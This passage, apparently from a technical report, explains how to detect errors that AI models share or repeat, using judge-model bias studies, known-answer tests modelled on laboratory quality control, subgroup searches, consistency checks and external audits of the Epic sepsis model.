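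How a judge model responds to confident wording matters because repeated errors often come with high confidence. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) builds test cases by pairing a plain correct answer with a false one claiming it is "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier research in which language-model judges marked down expressions of uncertainty but people didn't. A judge with this bias would favour a model that states a misconception firmly over one that hedges a correct answer.

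### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, as measured by CAPA. The correlation between score and CAPA was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

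Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for judging other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from its own company, because errors they shared with it counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because their right answers counted as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

This doesn't require a model to recognise or prefer its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores ten models gave their own work and other models' work. The raw gaps ran from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for one of the Qwen models, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. *Verification Mirage* (2026) looked only at wrong answers to questions about medical images and hid which model had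 written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models', even after adjustments for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

Shared error would explain both results. A model that always wrongly answers "aluminium" when asked for the lightest structural metal will tend to accept that answer from any source, and it is also the model most likely to give that answer.

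### A checker from another family

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured a checker's value as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers it receives. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, 88% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of eight points. If the checker accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to three points.

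The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family, smaller when it was another model from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. This may be partly because they had already checked their work. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their original answers.

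The gains that Lu and colleagues report depend on the first model trying again until the checker accepts an answer. Retrying works when the errors vary. If the first model gives the same wrong answer every time, retrying only repeats it, so the operator needs a person or another model to supply the right answer.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing, apparently produced by Claude Opus 4.6, and ran 900 reviews to compare how many errors different reviewers found. Two fresh reviews by the model that produced the work found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, or about 21 more errors. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than from using models from two developers. Reviews by the smaller Gemini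 2.5 Flash did no better than the same-model reviews.

Planted errors are also an easier target than the ones this experiment would ideally use. A model may notice a mistake that somebody else inserted and still overlook the mistakes it makes itself. (Song had to exclude one set of same-model reviews because their origin was uncertain, and the others lack raw output.)

### Sources, tools and tests

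A checker can use retrieved evidence instead of relying on what it learned in training. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical exam questions on which eight answers all agreed. Between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then retrieved evidence against each answer and asked the question again. The majority answer changed for 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without giving it any evidence, changed none of 746 majority answers.

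If 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers were wrong, and the evidence changed 20% of those and 4% of the rest, it would flag 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones. The flagged answers would be well worth a doctor's time, since nearly half would be wrong. The other 120 wrong answers would not be flagged.

A model can check itself in this way because the new information comes from outside. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system in which one context investigates claims on which several attempts disagree, while another challenges the claims that all the attempts share. The second context matters for constant errors because a system that examined only disagreements would miss them.

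Access to tools doesn't remove a judge model's biases. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database and confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows correctly. After a false comment from a supposed expert, the judge failed the program, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99. The comment would not have affected a script that counted the rows.

Executable tests are therefore a good option when someone can state the requirement exactly, for example that an invoice's items must add up to its total. But if the same model writes both the program and the test, both can contain the same misreading of the requirement.

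*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often two wrong formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do, share the same error. When both were written in the same formal language, they had the same wrong meaning 25% of the time on one set of programming problems and 10% on another, so comparing them would have exposed most of the faulty pairs. Writing the two in different languages cut these rates to 22% and 6%. The gain on the first set is modest, but using a second language does not require a second developer.

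### Reviewing agreements as well as disagreements

People can't check everything, so an obvious plan is to send them only the cases on which two models disagree. Suppose the insurer's model and a second model each get 60 of the 500 weekly claims wrong, and share 36 of those errors, the 60% overlap implied by the figures for leading judges:

| | Claims | Claims model wrong | What happens if people review only disagreements |
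|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 48 | 24 | Reviewers fix all 24 |
| Models agree | 452 | 36 | Nobody looks |

The error rate falls from 12% to 7.2%, still well above the 4% tolerance, and the remaining 36 errors recur every week. Reviewing more carefully wouldn't help, because the claims with these errors never reach the reviewers.

If reviewers also check 50 random agreements a week, they will find about four errors. After eight weeks, they will have checked 400 agreements and found about 32 errors. The estimated error rate after review is then 7.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.8% to 9.6%, so the insurer knows that its second model isn't enough. The reviewers will have fixed only about a ninth of the shared errors directly, but if a third of the errors they find are in shed claims, the insurer knows to work on those next.

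The number of errors among matching answers varies widely. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 questions. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared answers in two languages and found that only 225 of 11,401 matching pairs were wrong. An operator can't tell how common these errors are in its own system without checking some of the matching answers.

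The grader's marks also need checking. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science problems on which four models agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. In two, the models were right, but the grader failed to recognise the answer because it was written differently. In one of the other four, a chemistry problem, every model gave the energy per mole instead of the required energy per gram.

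## Experiments with known-answer tests and searches for failing groups

If every model in a comparison makes the same mistake, their answers match and nobody notices. Testing the models on cases with known answers can reveal the mistake. Medical laboratories have used such cases for decades, and their experience shows which kinds of known sample reveal a constant error.

### Control samples in medical laboratories

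A laboratory regularly measures an *internal control*, a sample from a large uniform batch, and plots the results on a control chart. It also joins an external quality scheme, whose organisers send the same sample to many laboratories and compare the results. *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* (Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues, 2022) dates the first such scheme to 1947, when about 60 American laboratories measured solutions of nine substances. Only about 35% of the results were satisfactory.

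Suppose a laboratory's cholesterol analyser has read 16% too high since the day it arrived. The internal control really contains 5.00 mmol/L, but the laboratory doesn't know that. It follows the usual practice, which Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues (2021) describe in *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories*, and takes its own average over ten days as the target. That average is 5.80, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so limits at three standard deviations are 5.50 and 6.10. An external sample with the same cholesterol content then arrives:

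| Check | Target | Reading | Deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control | 5.80, the laboratory's own average | 5.80 | 0% | Passes |
| External sample, peer target | 5.78, the median of laboratories using the same method | 5.80 | +0.3% | Passes |
| External sample, reference target | 5.00, from a reference method | 5.80 | +16% | Fails |

The last row uses the ±13% limit that the German organisation INSTAND applies to cholesterol, as Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) report in *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data*.

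The internal control is still useful because it runs more often than INSTAND's scheme, which runs only six times a year. If a reagent spoiled and the reading jumped to 6.30, the laboratory would find out at its next control measurement. *The Importance of Quality Assurance in Trace Analysis* stated in 1988 that a laboratory can easily evaluate its precision on its own but needs something from outside to evaluate its bias objectively.

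An external sample whose target value comes from peers' results may not reveal a bias, because the peers may share it. Schemes use peer targets partly because manufacturers often process control material, for example by freeze-drying it, which can make it react with a method differently from patients' blood. A difference between two methods may then come from the material. Ricós and colleagues conclude that a scheme can measure true inaccuracy only if its samples behave like patients' samples and have values from a reference method, but many schemes meet neither condition.

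Vierbaum and colleagues sent laboratories fresh serum from four donors alongside the processed samples, and obtained nearly 400 results for each. Most methods had a very similar bias on all four donors' serum, so their errors were constant in the sense used here. The bias varied more between batches of processed material. With one batch, every manufacturer's version of the Jaffé method for measuring creatinine gave results so far off that INSTAND blamed the material and rejected it.

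### A bias that both checks missed

Too much of the antibiotic gentamicin can damage a patient's kidneys and hearing, so hospitals measure its level in the blood. In May 2016 the manufacturer Roche recalled a gentamicin test in Australia because its results were 15% to 20% too high. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* (Koerbin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) investigates why one laboratory hadn't noticed the error.

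The laboratory's higher internal control had a target of 6.76 mg/L and a standard deviation of 0.21. If the control reacted as patients' samples did, a 15% bias would have put it nearly five standard deviations above a correct target. But the laboratory set its own targets and had last checked them in January 2016. That check may have built the bias into the target, because the average of patients' results at a second laboratory using the same test had already moved by November 2015. The control still broke the chart's rules ten times before the recall, but the staff treated these as warnings that went away on retesting.

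The external scheme compared the laboratory with others using the same test and found nothing wrong. As a group, Roche's users got clearly different results from users of other methods, but Roche's users probably attributed the difference to the sample material.

The laboratory reintroduced the test in October 2016 with a correction factor from Roche that made its results 20% too low. Several controls fell below the lower limit this time. The laboratory was still using limits from a different manufacturer's test and was considering widening them, so it only kept watch. The second recall came five months later. (Doctors who reviewed patients' records found no harm from either error.)

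Koerbin and colleagues also tested alarms that track patients' own results. A moving average of 100 results would have detected the first bias about two months before the recall, but it missed the second because gentamicin levels vary widely between patients. These alarms detect changes, so they would also have missed a bias present from the beginning.

### Known-answer cases in live traffic

An operator of an AI system can run tests much like those of an external scheme with reference values. The insurer asks its claims experts to decide 200 invented or closed claims from the documents, then slips some into the claims model's queue each week. The model processes them like any other claims, software compares its decisions with the experts', and the insurer removes the test claims before anyone gets paid. If the model gets 24 of the 200 wrong, its error rate on them is 12%, three times the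 tolerance. The insurer doesn't have to wait for labels, because the experts have already decided the cases.

Running the same cases every week is a good way to detect change, but the insurer learns little more about a constant error after the first run. If the model always gives the same answers, running 50 cases weekly for a year produces 2,600 results but only 50 cases' worth of information about the error rate. The insurer needs new cases to make the estimate more precise.

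Old cases are still worth keeping because a supplier can change a model without renaming it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions about eligibility and insurance cover under written rules. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rules rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same model name. In the March tests, no language model accepted an ineligible applicant or an uncovered claim, so a test containing only such cases would have found no mistakes.

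The error rate on test cases also applies only to similar cases. In the earlier example where the policy no longer covers garden sheds, the model gets 12% of live claims wrong. If the test set contained no shed claims, the measured rate would be about 4.3%. Giannoli and colleagues recommend controls that cover both healthy and diseased ranges, including values near the points where doctors would change a treatment. The insurer's test set would similarly include handwritten invoices, unusual property and claims that only just qualify. The test claims must also be as messy as real ones, just as control material should behave like blood.

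Test cases can also leak into a model's training data, in which case the model may have memorized the answers. The insurer can check for this by writing new cases of the same kinds. If the model gets 98% of 200 old cases right and 88% of 200 new ones, the gap is about four standard errors, so either the old cases have leaked or the new ones are harder. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) replaced every name in a set of factual claims with an invented one so that models couldn't answer from memory.

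Leakage can also be indirect. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) used the same language model to relabel training data and to help correct their test. They therefore treat the resulting system's score on that test as weaker evidence than its scores on other tests.

Correct answers can also go out of date. A test set from last year would include shed claims marked "pay", so the model would pass by making the mistake that the insurer wants to find, and a retrained model that refused these claims would seem worse. The insurer can avoid this by recording which policy clause each answer depends on and having experts decide those cases again whenever the clause changes. An answer can also be based on the wrong measure from the start, as when the developers of a US health algorithm used patients' costs as a stand-in for their illness.

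### Whether a plateau comes from the model or the labels

When a model's score stops improving, the remaining errors may come from the model or from wrong labels. INSTAND suspected the sample when every manufacturer's Jaffé test failed on it. Similarly, when every AI model fails on the same item, the label is often wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 66 image classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet pictures whose original labels other researchers have since checked by hand. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 pictures where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label, 61% of the labels were wrong.

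Guo relates these figures with a short formula:

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of pictures that are mislabelled, $f$ is the share of pictures that every classifier fails, $c$ is the share of mislabelled pictures that every classifier fails, and $\theta$ is the share of mislabelled pictures among those that every classifier fails. With $\pi$ = 11.1%, $f$ = 3.8% and $\theta$ = 61%, $c$ is about 21%. Every classifier fails about 1.7% of correctly labelled pictures, so a mislabelled picture was roughly 12 times as likely to be failed by every classifier.

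It is therefore worth rechecking the label when every classifier gets a picture wrong. The label may still be correct, as it was for 39% of these pictures. Many of those showed several objects, and only 11% of all the failures were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

A better first step is to estimate how accurate the labels are. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, gives a simple example. Two sources of evidence agreed on 62.3% of the test labels, and a listener's check suggested that 99.3% of those were right. For the other 37.7%, the figure was 93.5%. The weighted average is

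$$0.623 \times 99.3\% + 0.377 \times 93.5\% = 97.1\%$$

The best model scored 86.1%, about 11 points lower, so label mistakes can't explain most of its errors. The estimate relies on one person listening to 197 clips, but it would have to be very wrong to change that conclusion.

When the score is closer to the ceiling, someone has to examine the errors one by one. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists do this for 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to the question or its official answer, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt 6)$, even though it equals the official answer, $\sqrt 6 P/18$. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on a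 condensed matter benchmark.

The proportion of errors caused by the labels or scoring, rather than the model, varies a lot between tests. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) examined the last 58 errors on a test of medical calculations and attributed 19 to the labels or scoring and 29 to the model. The cause of the other ten was unclear.

An audit that examines only apparent errors tends to underestimate the model's error rate. On four of the six physics benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a set of runs. They would have missed any question where the model gave the same wrong answer as the official one. Suppose the insurer labels 500 claims and the model disagrees with 60 labels. Experts find that 45 of those labels are wrong, which leaves 15 model errors, or 3%. If they also recheck 100 of the 440 matches and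 find three where both the label and the model are wrong, that suggests about 13 more errors among all the matches. The error rate is then about 5.6%, above the tolerance.

The pattern of wrong answers can also help show whether the models or the official answer is at fault. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) attributes a failure to the models only after three checks. Reordering the model's numbers, flipping a sign or changing the units must not produce the official value. Someone must be able to derive the official value independently, or several leading models must arrive at it. And the disagreement must not come from another reasonable reading of the question or from differences between published formulas. On one problem in the paper, all 12 correct answers came from the strongest models, while the 36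 wrong ones were spread over more than 40 orders of magnitude and never repeated a non-zero value, which suggests that the models were at fault. If the 36 had agreed on one value, the cause could have been either an error in the official answer or a misconception shared by the models.

Wrong labels in training data can also limit a model's accuracy. For years, the best systems for identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses scored between 79% and 83%. Philippov and colleagues had professional lexicographers correct a test set, changing 211 labels and removing 56 unanswerable items, and the best models of 2026 scored about 95% on it. Better models account for part of that rise. The researchers also had leading models relabel the training data, then retrained three older systems on it without changing their design. These systems improved by several points on test sets that had not been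 relabelled for the experiment, so the old training labels had caused part of the plateau.

Some of the remaining disagreement is over items that have no right answer. On the hardest items, the three lexicographers agreed only moderately with each other (0.537 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters).

### Simple questions that strong models miss

A developer who assumes that the last 5% of errors are label mistakes won't look for real model errors among them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 popular benchmarks to see which errors remained. They gave each question to several models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected wrong labels or discarded the questions.

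| Benchmark | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Almost all of the leading models of January 2025 still made mistakes on almost every benchmark. One question described someone who stirs coffee with a pen, after which "it got full of ink", and most of the models wrongly answered that "it" was the pen.

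Vendrow and colleagues then looked for patterns in these failures and tested them on new questions. One model had named the first of two events when asked which happened second. The researchers generated more questions in this form, and three models got over 85% of them wrong, while some other models were unaffected. In another failure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 students by six seats per bus, got exactly 737 buses and rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of new problems whose answers were prime numbers. An alert based on disagreement would have had a reasonable chance of catching the second error but probably not the first.

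Current models have moved far beyond school arithmetic, but they still fail some questions every time. By Ansari and colleagues' corrected scores, GPT-5.6-Sol got 21% of its attempts wrong on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. It failed all four attempts on ten of the 116 questions, and those 40 attempts make up about 40% of its failures. (The four wrong answers to a question weren't necessarily the same.)

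The physicists also examined 45 questions, across all six benchmarks, on which the model got at most one of four attempts right. Sometimes it answered a similar question instead of the one asked. In all four attempts at one problem, it found the correct numbers 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. In all four attempts at another, it used a wavelength that it had been told to exclude. Each pattern rests on only a few questions, and the physicists didn't test the patterns on new ones, so the patterns are still hypotheses. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 AI agents, also reports that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.

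### Finding a failing group

People searching for a slice with a high error rate usually don't know at the start which feature matters. The insurer labels several hundred decisions, and software turns each claim into an embedding, so that similar claims lie close together. The software then looks for clusters with many errors. A person or a language model reads the claims in a cluster and proposes a description, such as "garden sheds". This description is only a guess about why the errors lie together, so the insurer tests it by drawing new claims that fit it and having experts decide them.

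Interest in the problem grew after a 2020 paper by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on "hidden stratification" in medical images. One of their examples was a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those without one. The model performed poorly on patients doctors had not yet treated, which was not visible in the overall figure.

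In 2022 Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino, which clusters cases by both content and error and then describes the clusters in words. They tested it on 1,235 known failing groups. Domino found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

In a small 2023 study, Johnson and colleagues tested whether such tools help people. They showed 15 participants 40 slices from two algorithms and asked them where an object-detection model did badly. The tools were somewhat better than a naive baseline, but participants had trouble forming a correct hypothesis from a set of pictures. The more recent work by Vendrow and colleagues avoids some of this difficulty, because a language model's written reasoning can reveal what went wrong and researchers can easily generate new questions, which a hospital can't do with patients.

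Few monitoring methods of any kind have been tested in real use. Naveed and colleagues found that only nine of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool had evaluated it in live production.

A small group can fail completely without pushing the overall error rate above the tolerance. Suppose 2% of the insurer's claims involve one repair company, and the model gets all of those wrong, along with 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 3.96%, just within the tolerance. At 500 claims a week, the company's customers get about 520 wrong decisions a year.

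A random sample of 500 claims would contain about ten from this company, and only about 3% of such samples would contain four or fewer. Ten are enough if the insurer thinks to look at them. If all ten are wrong, the insurer can be 95% confident that the model fails on at least 74% of such claims. Ten claims are far less informative when a group's error rate is more moderate. If five were wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

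The hard part is knowing which group of claims to check. The sample would contain about 20 errors, half from this company and half from elsewhere, and the claims would also differ by region, type of damage, length, language, form version and many other features.

### False finds from testing many groups

Software can test each of those features, but some groups will look bad by chance. Suppose it tests 200 groups of ten claims, and the model's true error rate is 4% in all of them. About 5.8% of the groups will contain two or more errors, so the software would wrongly report about 12 groups as having an error rate of at least 20%.

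The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5% across all 200 groups, each group's chance must be below 0.025%, which here requires at least five errors in ten. The repair company's group would easily qualify. But a group with a 30% error rate would reach five errors only about 15% of the time.

Labelling new cases usually works better. If the insurer flags every group with two or more errors, it will catch the group with the 30% error rate about 85% of the time, along with about 12 false suspects. Experts then decide 30 new claims from each flagged group, which takes around 400 labels in total. They should find about nine errors in the real failing group and about one in each of the others. The new claims also give a fair estimate of the failing group's error rate, whereas an estimate from the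 original ten would be too high because the insurer selected the group for its errors on those claims.

Experts should also recheck the original labels in a suspect group. Guo's results suggest that cases with persistent failures are unusually likely to be mislabelled, so a cluster of apparent model errors could be one careless labeller's mistakes.

### Metamorphic tests

Some checks need no correct answers at all. A *metamorphic test* changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Reordering the items on an invoice shouldn't change the decision on a claim, for instance, and adding cover to a policy should never turn "pay" into "refuse". (Swapping the order of two answers to expose a judge model's position bias is a test of this kind.)

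The rule for two disagreeing models also applies when one model changes an answer that should have stayed the same. If reordering the items changes the decision on 6% of claims, the model's error rate is at least 3% on the original claims, the reordered ones, or both.

These tests used to expose many errors in language models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites earlier work on the 100 school maths problems it uses, in which adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. Its own tests found that stronger models now mostly handle changes of format and wording. The worst failures came when the researchers gave a problem an impossible premise. A model fails such a problem if it gives an answer instead of saying that there is none.

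### Logical relations between answers

A model's answers to related questions can also contradict each other. Potash tested whether models obey the law of total probability, which gives the probability of an event $X$ from the possible states $z$ of something unknown:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

In one test item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One source, a newspaper, has a 25.8% chance of being careful. If it is careful, the plant has an 11.4% chance of closing, and if it is careless, 37.4%. The overall chance of closing must therefore be $0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374$, or 30.7%. Potash asked models for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that no answer could influence another. It then compared each model's direct answer for the overall chance with the value implied by its other answers.

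Potash measured the gap in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. If a model's direct estimate was 40% and its parts implied 30.7%, the gap would be 0.41.

A gap could come from answers that vary with the wording of the question. To separate this from a lasting contradiction, Potash asked some items in three wordings. If $\bar r_i$ is the average gap on item $i$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between wordings, then

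$$(\text{persistent gap})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

The last term removes the noise that remains after averaging three wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
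| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 |

An asterisk marks a persistent gap whose 95% interval excludes zero. The persistent gap squares each item's gap before averaging, so a few large contradictions can make it bigger than the average gap, as for DeepSeek. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap remained however Potash worded the questions. The intervals are wide because each model had only 83 comparisons.

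Simpler checks would have missed these contradictions. Every model's probabilities for the unknown states added up to almost exactly 100%.

Potash also knew the true probabilities, and found that larger gaps went with larger errors in all seven models, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly automatic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap alone doesn't show which answer is wrong. When the gap was large, Gemini's direct answers were usually worse than its parts, while Haiku's and DeepSeek's were usually better. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two large gaps and Claude Opus 5.5 only four, too few to tell which answers were usually worse.

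A small gap is much weaker evidence. Even on items where the two routes nearly agreed, the models' average errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.41, and an error of 0.41 is about the difference between 50% and 60%. Some of this error came from items that used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, since models can reasonably interpret those words differently.

A model can also pass every check of this kind and be wrong. Suppose a policy excludes sheds, so the correct probability that a shed claim deserves payment is zero, but the claims model puts it at 97% whether wind or hail caused the damage. Its overall probability is then 97%, as the law of total probability requires, and it gives the same answer when someone rewords the claim or reorders the invoice.

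## Outside audits of prediction systems in use

An organisation that runs a prediction model may have no good record of the outcomes, or its record may repeat the model's mistake. In the hospital cases below, researchers who hadn't built the model found its errors by checking its predictions against their own labels.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

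Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by federal surveillance criteria, or by a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. The AUROC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the results were:

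| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was therefore 33%, and the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alerts that were right, was 12%. Picking the same number of patients at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases with a PPV of 7%, so the model was not much better than chance. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and hadn't received timely antibiotics, so about one alert in 38 identified a case the doctors had missed.

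On average, the model flagged about 150 hospitalizations a week and missed about 38 in which the patient had sepsis. The weekly alert count could have stayed near 150 for years, and no one watching it would have had a reason to look for the missed cases.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's view that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. A higher threshold does reduce false alarms, but it can't catch more cases, so the sensitivity would be at most 33%. The objection doesn't affect the AUROC, which covers every threshold.

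Different definitions of sepsis better explain the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when sepsis began. The timing matters because the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. If the label puts the start of sepsis after that order, the model gets credit for predicting something the doctor already suspected.

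A later study tested this on 77,000 adults at the same hospital (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, for predictions made before the first sign of treatment (2 Minute Medicine, *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*).

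### Whether the sepsis model's error was constant

A single AUROC for ten months doesn't show whether the model did equally badly each month. The best evidence that the problem lasted comes from later audits. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston during 2023. The model's first version flagged 41% of the patients who had sepsis at any point in their stay, and for half of those it flagged, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

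*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pools results for 922,754 patients and reports an AUROC of 0.65. The results varied greatly between sites, and almost none of that variation was due to chance. Because the audits took place at different hospitals in different years and used different definitions of sepsis, they can't separate changes over time from differences between hospitals. They suggest, though, that the first version of Epic's sepsis model had been weak in many places since soon after its release. If so, a hospital that compared the model's current and past performance would have found little change.

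### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. (Andrew Wong was the first author of both validations.) For each system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

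| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

These AUROCs are much better than the first version's, but at least 74% of the flagged patients at every site didn't have sepsis. PPV is low partly because sepsis is rare. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

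The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

The first version kept running in the background at all four systems, so the two versions could be compared on the same patients. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%, and the second version did better at every site. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan audit, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, while 95 had the second.

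This design is good for comparing the two versions, because differences between hospitals can't explain the result, but it is less useful for measuring stability. Each site contributed between two and 17 months of data, starting when it switched to the new version, and the published figures combine all the months at each site. The study therefore shows that the first version still performed worse years after its release, but not that either version's error rate was constant.

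### Scoring patients and scoring predictions

A patient who stays in hospital for five days gets 480 scores from the model, and there are two common ways to judge them. An auditor can ask whether the model ever flagged the patient before sepsis began, or whether each score was right about the next few hours. The same scores can look very different under the two methods. Take four invented patients:

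| Patient | Scores above the threshold | Per patient | Per prediction, next four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis on Thursday | 16, all on Monday | Caught | 16 false alarms, 16 misses |
| Sepsis on Thursday | 16, in the four hours before | Caught | 16 correct alarms |
| No sepsis, stays a week | 20 | One false alarm | 20 false alarms |
| No sepsis, home in five hours | None | Correct | 20 correct scores |

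The model flags three patients, including both sepsis cases, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 67% when counted per patient. When each prediction is counted separately, 16 of its 52 alarms are correct, a PPV of 31%. Those 16 alarms cover half of the 32 scores that came within four hours of sepsis.

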